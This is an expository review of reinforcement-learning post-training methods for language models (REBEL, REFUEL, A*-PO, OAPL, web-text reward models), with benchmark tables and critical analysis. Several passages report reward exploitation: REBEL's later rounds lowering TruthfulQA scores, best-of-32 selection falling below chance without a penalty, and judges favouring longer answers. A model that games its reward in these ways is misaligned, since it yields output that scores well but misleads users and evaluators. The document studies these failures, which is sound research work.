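The main results for DR-PO and REBEL are based on GPT-4's judgments of about 600 summaries per evaluation. At that sample size, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of almost two percentage points from sampling alone. Differences in set-up can have a larger effect. The two papers report PPO win rates of 62.3% and 67.4% for the same task and model size, but with different supervised and reward models. This five-point gap is larger than REBEL's lead over PPO.

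Both papers also print an example in which GPT-4, the judge, rejects the human summary as too brief. A win rate above 50% may therefore partly reflect fuller summaries rather than better ones. This matters less when comparing two trained models that write under the same length limit.

Response length also affected the results of a chat test. Gao and colleagues compared REBEL with APA, another training method, on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges responses against GPT-4 Turbo's. REBEL had the higher win rate after a correction for length (17.3% to 14.7%), but APA had the higher rate without it (14.2% to 12.8%).

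A later test used Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. For each prompt, the model wrote five responses, and REBEL trained on the best and worst according to a reward model. The researchers ran three rounds and measured, among other things, AlpacaEval, Arena Hard (difficult user requests, again with a language model as judge) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common false answers):

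| Model | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena Hard | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 before training | 22.9 | 22.3 | 51.7 |
| DPO | 44.9 | 34.0 | 51.8 |
| REBEL, round 1 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 51.8 |
| REBEL, round 2 | 50.0 | 30.4 | 50.3 |
| REBEL, round 3 | 49.7 | 30.0 | 49.8 |

The first round of training improved scores on all three benchmarks. The second raised the AlpacaEval score slightly but lowered the other two, and after the third the model did worse on TruthfulQA than before training. The AlpacaEval score alone would not have revealed this decline. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training dataset. Exploitation of the reward model is also possible, because these runs had no penalty for moving away from the original model and β was only one millionth in the first round. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

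### REFUEL: learning from whole conversations

REBEL treats each response as a separate problem, but in a conversation an early response changes what comes later. The usual shortcut is to treat everything before the last response in a recorded conversation as a long prompt, and train only on that last response. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, find the same weakness in this method as in behaviour cloning. The model trains on earlier turns written by another model, but in use it has to continue from its own, including any mistakes. Training only on the last response also doesn't reward the model for asking an early question that leads to a better response three turns later.

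Their method, REFUEL, applies REBEL's regression to the rest of the conversation:

1. The current model talks with a user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. The model writes two alternative responses at that point.
3. The model and the user continue each version to the end.
4. A reward model scores both complete conversations.
5. REBEL's loss fits the difference in log-probability changes for the two responses to the difference in final scores, divided by β.

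Suppose a user asks for a travel plan, and the model can either ask about the budget or answer at once. In one pair of continuations, the conversation scores 0.8 if the model asks and 0.5 if it answers. In another pair, the scores are 0.4 and 0.3. The differences, 0.3 and 0.1, depend partly on chance, but least squares fits their average, 0.2, which estimates how much better it is to ask first. With β = 1, the update would multiply the odds of asking rather than answering by e^0.2, or about 1.22. REFUEL generates the rest of each conversation, so it doesn't need a value network to predict how the conversation will end.

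Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in conversations of up to five turns. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, played the user. GPT-4 then compared the results with those of the untrained 8B model in 500 test conversations, which gave these win rates:

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL, last turn of recorded conversations | 51.6 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 48.4 | 42.2 | 46.7 |
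| REBEL, any turn, recorded history | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REBEL, last turn, model's own history | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, two rounds | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

Training on the model's own history and training on all turns each help, and REFUEL does both. According to the abstract, the 8B model beat Llama 3.1 70B in long conversations. It did so only at turns 4 and 5, by 4.2 and 3.2 points, and each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Llama 3.1 70B had the higher average win rate.

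The second row of the table resembles DR-PO in that the model restarts from recorded text, but here the model's own history worked better. In DR-PO's summarisation task, the recorded text was the start of a good human answer. In a conversation, the recorded text also includes an exchange that the trained model might never have had.

### What simulated users can show

A simulated user is cheap to run, so researchers can continue thousands of conversations twice from the same point, which would be impractical with people. This makes it useful for comparing training methods. The REFUEL results support the claim that a model learns to handle long conversations better when it trains on its own conversations.

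These results don't show that people would prefer the trained model. REFUEL's training used the same simulated user as the test, so the model may have learned patterns specific to that user, while methods trained on recorded conversations had no such exposure. The fairest comparison is with the version of REBEL that also used the simulator but trained only on the last turn, which REFUEL beats by an average of 2.4 points. Language models also provided the reward and judged the results, so the evaluation could miss a weakness they share with the simulated user. Real users lose patience, change their minds and misread answers in ways that Llama may not imitate.

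In an earlier paper, *Interactive Text Generation* (2023), Felix Faltings, Brantley and colleagues also used simulated users to train models. The simulated users edited drafts towards a target text, and the models did better than non-interactive ones given the same number of edits. Unlike these simulated users, people often don't know exactly which text they want.

Gao and colleagues also ran a test without a simulated user, taking each conversation's questions from a dataset in advance. On the Anthropic dialogues, where people had written the questions, REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons against the untrained model, and the best version of REBEL won 80.2%. On UltraInteract, a set of reasoning tasks, the figures were 79.6% and 73.4%. The version of REBEL that restarted from recorded histories at any turn won only 34.4% there, so it did worse than the untrained model. The fixed questions do not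 depend on the model's replies, so a model that asks about the user's budget, for example, gets no answer.

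## Training on checked answers and unlabelled text

In mathematics and programming, a short program can often provide a more reliable reward than a reward model. It compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. People don't have to compare responses, but they still have to supply the problems and the answers or tests. The program checks only the result, so a response that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning also earns 1.

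Since 2025, Brantley and his co-authors have used rewards based on checked answers to look for training methods that need less compute. Reasoning models write very long responses, so generating them during training takes a lot of compute. PPO also requires a value network, and GRPO requires several new responses to each prompt.

### A\*-PO: estimating the best value in advance

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, introduced A\*-PO, which avoids both costs. Like REBEL, it starts from the logarithm of the exact solution, which holds for every response:

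β · log[π\*(y | x) / π_anchor(y | x)] = r(x, y) − V\*(x)

V\*(x) is the highest attainable score for the prompt, β · log Z(x). REBEL cancels this unknown by comparing two responses. A\*-PO estimates it instead, using responses from the anchor:

V\*(x) = β · log(average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over responses from the anchor)

In the median example at β = 1, the average of e and 1 is 1.86, and its logarithm is 0.62. The advantage is therefore 1 − 0.62 = 0.38 for "7" and 0 − 0.62 = −0.62 for "0". These advantages match the changes in log-probability in the REBEL example.

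The method has two stages:

1. Before training, the anchor writes eight responses to each prompt. The program checks them, and the formula gives an estimate of V\*.
2. During training, the current model writes one response to each prompt. An update then reduces the square of β · log[π(y | x) / π_anchor(y | x)] − (r(x, y) − estimated V\*), and the model writes new responses.

The anchor is the original model, which never changes, so stage one runs only once and can be spread across many machines in parallel. PPO and GRPO measure advantages against the current model's value, which they have to keep re-estimating as the model improves. The derivation uses a single β, but the experiments used 0.5 in stage one, for a smoother estimate, and 0.001 in stage two, so the model could move further from the anchor to increase its reward.

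The main test used MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions. These are the results for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, which scored 62.8% on the MATH500 test before training:

| Method | Training time (hours) | Peak memory | KL from the anchor | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20.5 | 92.8% | 0.133 | 74.4% |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 77.8% | 0.172 | 73.2% |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 98.8% | 0.124 | 74.6% |
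| A\*-PO | 11.0 | 76.6% | 0.078 | 76.2% |

A\*-PO's time includes stage one. The saving in time is much clearer than the gain in accuracy. With 500 questions, a score near 75% has a standard error of about two points, and at the two smaller model sizes another method scored slightly higher than A\*-PO. GRPO drew only two responses per prompt here, the fewest it can use, so larger groups might have made it more accurate but even slower.

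A\*-PO also saved time on long responses. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of 16,384 tokens took 49 hours with A\*-PO, 88 with PPO and 90 with GRPO. Average accuracy on four competitions was almost the same, at 21.6% for A\*-PO, 21.5% for PPO and 21.0% for GRPO.

### The starting model must sometimes succeed

If all eight of the anchor's responses are wrong, the estimate of V\* is 0. Further wrong responses then have an advantage of 0, and the model learns nothing useful from that prompt unless it writes a correct answer. The theory behind A\*-PO therefore assumes that the anchor solves every training problem with probability at least v, where v > 0.

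Brantley and colleagues prove that A\*-PO's average reward then approaches that of the best policy. The part of the shortfall that comes from estimating V\* is at most proportional to

√m / N^(1/4), where m is the smaller of 1/v and e^(1/β) − 1

and N is the number of anchor responses per prompt. If the anchor succeeds at least 5% of the time, m is at most 20. Without that condition and with β = 0.001, m would be about e^1000, a number with more than 400 digits. Even with the condition, halving this part of the bound takes 16 times as many responses. The paper also proves that ordinary gradient descent is enough for a simple class of policies, but not for neural networks.

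A\*-PO does not need the bonuses that ConRL, the algorithm for learning within limits, required to try unfamiliar actions. An anchor that sometimes succeeds already produces correct answers to learn from. Brantley and his co-authors do not expect training to solve problems that the anchor fails even in many attempts. In one test with a 3-billion-parameter model, dropping every problem that the anchor failed in all eight attempts cut training time by 28% and slightly raised accuracy.

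Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much the starting success rate matters. They rewarded models only for writing an exact film quotation or, in another experiment, for correctly answering one competition problem. They did not use A\*-PO, but the same difficulty affects any method that learns from its own successes:

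| Task and model | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Quotation, Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.92% | 10.2% |

Every model that started at 0% stayed there, including several trained to avoid the right response. Starting above 0% did not guarantee success in the available training time, and the two models that started near 4% ended with very different results. These findings are compatible with A\*-PO's theory, in which the bound grows as v shrinks.

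Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 3.9% to 92.2% when a language model judge gave partial credit for five intermediate steps of the mathematics problem. A version that started at 0% still never reached the answer, although its average reward rose as it learned some of the steps. The limit therefore depends on the reward as well as the starting model. Clay and colleagues built this judge for a single problem whose solution they knew, and doing the same for thousands of problems would be hard.

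Brantley also co-developed two other methods in 2025, Q# and value-guided search, which steer a language model as it writes instead of retraining it. A second network learns to predict the final reward from a partial response, and the system favours continuations with a high predicted reward. Q# does this one token at a time, and its theory relies on the same nonzero-success condition. Steering adds computation every time someone uses the model, whereas A\*-PO adds it only during training.

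### OAPL: learning from an older model's responses

A\*-PO still needs new responses from the current model, which large training systems often can't provide. In these systems, one copy of the model writes responses on software built for speed while another copy learns from them, so the first copy's weights become outdated. Even when their weights match, the two copies can give the same text slightly different probabilities because they run on different software. The usual correction, importance sampling, weights each token by the ratio of its probabilities under the two copies, but these ratios become erratic as the copies diverge.

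Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, drop this correction. Their method, OAPL, uses the writing copy as the anchor:

1. Give both copies the same weights.
2. Let the writing copy produce a group of eight responses to each prompt, and estimate V\* from that group.
3. Train the learning copy on these responses with A\*-PO's regression, measuring the penalty from the writing copy.
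4. After a set number of updates, discard the responses and return to step 1.

Training can reuse old responses because the best policy satisfies the equation for V\* on every response, whichever model wrote it, and so has zero error on old data if the estimate of V\* is exact. As in REBEL, the penalty limits the change in each round but not the total change. Ritter and colleagues add no penalty for moving away from the original model because they aim only to maximise the reward.

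In the mathematics test, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with OAPL, synchronising the two copies every 50 updates. They compared it with GRPO with importance sampling, which used responses at most one update old. OAPL was more accurate on all three sets of competition problems, whether the models had one, five or ten attempts. The researchers measured accuracy from ten responses per problem and averaged each run's highest accuracy over three runs. Using each run's highest accuracy raises the scores of both methods, but the full training curves also show OAPL ahead and more stable. The researchers tried four pairs of β values for OAPL and reported the best, but they describe no similar search for GRPO.

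Responses became much less varied during training with GRPO, but not with OAPL. Varied responses help when a model has many attempts at a problem. With up to 256 attempts, both trained models solved more problems than the original model, and OAPL did better than GRPO on average. Ritter and colleagues see these gains as evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. The gains are still consistent with the nonzero-success condition, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will usually fail all 256.

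The programming test used much older data. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the researchers removed the problems it never solved. They then trained the model for over 400 updates without collecting new responses. A second round used new solutions to 4,000 of the problems. The final model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained from the same starting model with a version of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 responses, while DeepCoder used about 650,000.

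This comparison slightly favours OAPL. Ritter and colleagues evaluated four versions from the second round and reported the best one on the 279 test problems. They also could not reproduce DeepCoder's published accuracy of 60.6%, so they compared OAPL with the lower figure they measured. The reduction in training responses is too large for either choice to explain.

### Why two values of β matter

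As with A\*-PO, OAPL's derivation uses one β, but its experiments used two different values, 0.001 for the penalty and 1 for the advantage. In *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026) argue that both methods work because the two values differ.

Suppose two of eight responses are correct. The estimated value, and so each response's advantage, depends heavily on β:

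| β used for the advantage | Estimated value | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | −0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | −0.36 |
| Very large | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

A very small β makes the estimate close to the best reward in the group, and a very large β makes it close to the average. At the start of a round, each response's weight in the update is proportional to its advantage. With β = 0.001 throughout, the first update would barely encourage the correct responses and mostly discourage the wrong ones.

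Sakhi and colleagues then work out which policy the regression leads to when an older model supplied the data. Let ρ be the factor by which that policy multiplies a response's probability. It satisfies

log ρ + τρ = A/β

Here, A is the response's advantage, β is the strength of the penalty, and τ is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. If τ is zero, ρ is exp(A/β), as in the exact solution. If τ is positive, large advantages have less effect. When A/β = 5, the exact solution multiplies the probability by 148, while τ = 1 multiplies it by about 3.7. If τ is negative, the factor is larger than in the exact solution, and small errors in the advantage can change it greatly.

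They prove that with a single β and a limited number of responses, random error in the estimated value normally makes τ negative. A large enough β for the advantage makes τ positive. They call this effect "implicit pessimism", because the policy does not put heavy weight on a few old responses that happened to score well.

They fix this by setting the advantage to the reward minus the group's average reward, plus β. In the example with β = 0.001, a correct response gets an advantage of 0.751 and a wrong one gets −0.249. This rule guarantees that τ is at least 1 and needs only one β. Adding a constant to every advantage doesn't change the goal of ordinary policy-gradient methods, but here it changes the policy that training aims for.

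The team tested the fix on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with β at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and with data up to 32, 128 and 256 updates old. Training with the fix stayed stable in every setting, while their version of OAPL collapsed at small β and became erratic on older data. However, their formula for it uses the same β for the advantage and the penalty, which Ritter and colleagues did not do. The tests therefore support the claim that using a single β is fragile, but they don't show that the fix improves on OAPL as its developers ran it.

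The explanation fits A\*-PO less well. The analysis assumes data from an older model, whereas A\*-PO's second stage trains on the current model's responses. In Brantley and colleagues' tests, accuracy improved as they lowered the β for the advantage from infinity, which gives the plain average, towards 1/8. They warned that still smaller values could make the estimate of V\* too high for the model to reach. Both papers therefore advise against a very small β for the advantage, but the A\*-PO results don't support using the plain average.

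### Reward models from web text

No program can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful. For tasks like this, developers still need a reward model, but the human comparisons used to train one are slow and expensive to collect. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), including Brantley, tried to train a reward model on ordinary, unlabelled web pages.

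Their method cuts text from mathematical web pages into chunks of 1,536 tokens. The first 512 tokens of each chunk serve as the prompt and the remaining 1,024 as the response. In a batch of 32 chunks, each prompt has one true response and 31 taken from other chunks. The reward model learns to score the true response higher than the others, using the same Bradley-Terry formula as for human preferences. Each batch gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons.

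For example, one beginning might be a question about the height of a room whose floor is 24 by 48 feet and whose diagonal, from a bottom corner to the opposite top corner, is 56 feet. The true continuation calculates the height, 16 feet. A false continuation might calculate the volume of a box. Both are about geometry, so the model has to identify which one follows from the question.

These near misses were important. When the researchers allowed cuts in the middle of a sentence, a batch often contained neighbouring chunks of the same page, and the average gain on the main test was 7.7 points. When they cut only between sentences, batches mixed more unrelated pages and the gain was 0.8 points.

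The main test was RewardBench 2, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *RewardBench 2*, built from new human prompts to test whether reward models pick the better response. They report that its scores correlate strongly with how useful a reward model is in practice. After training on 11 million tokens, a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B had these peak gains over its untrained starting point:

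| Part of RewardBench 2 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16.1 |
| Safety | 5.4 |
| Other skills | 7.4 |
| Average | 7.7 |

The gain in safety is surprising because the training text was about mathematics, and the experiments do not show what caused it. The absolute scores are modest. This reward model averaged 36.2%, compared with 74.7% for the best-known comparison model of the same size, which was trained on curated preferences. A 7-billion-parameter version reached 57.0% and ranked fifth of 11 models of its size. It started from a Qwen model already trained to follow instructions, so it may have inherited some human guidance.

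Fan and colleagues also used the 7-billion-parameter reward model to train other language models with GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 26.8% to 42.0% on MATH. But an untrained version of the reward model, with a randomly initialised scoring layer, raised the same model to 39.9%, so training the reward model on web text accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points. The trained reward model beat the untrained one by 0.7 to 2.1 points in all four comparisons.

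Clay and colleagues' experiments suggest one way that an uninformative reward can help. They gave a mathematical Qwen model random rewards on a narrow set of mathematics prompts, and its accuracy rose. They attribute this to training reinforcing whatever the model already tends to write, which helps if those responses are usually right. The same treatment cut another model's accuracy on school mathematics from 86% to about 32%. This may be only part of the explanation for Fan and colleagues' result, because an untrained reward model gives the same text the same score each time and so is not purely random.

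A further test showed signs of reward exploitation. A language model wrote up to 32 answers to a problem, and the reward model selected the one it scored highest. Without a penalty on extreme scores, as the number of answers grew, accuracy rose at first but then fell below that of choosing at random. With the penalty, which Fan and colleagues used in their main method, accuracy rose and then levelled off.

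Web text may be most useful as preparation for training on human feedback. When the researchers then trained on curated preferences, a Llama model that had first learned from web text gained 10.4 points on average, compared with 6.5 for one that had not. In safety, the first model gained 24.4 points and the second 8.1. The researchers describe the method as a way to reduce the need for human feedback, not to replace it.

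Continuation pairs record which text came next, even when people would not want that text. A web page's wrong or rude answer to a question is still marked as better than text from elsewhere, and so are instructions that follow a dangerous request. The pairs also never compare two fitting answers to the same question, such as a clear one and a confusing one, or a refusal and a harmful reply. A reward model can learn from these pairs that a response should follow from its prompt, but it has to learn people's wishes about honesty, tact or refusal from another source.
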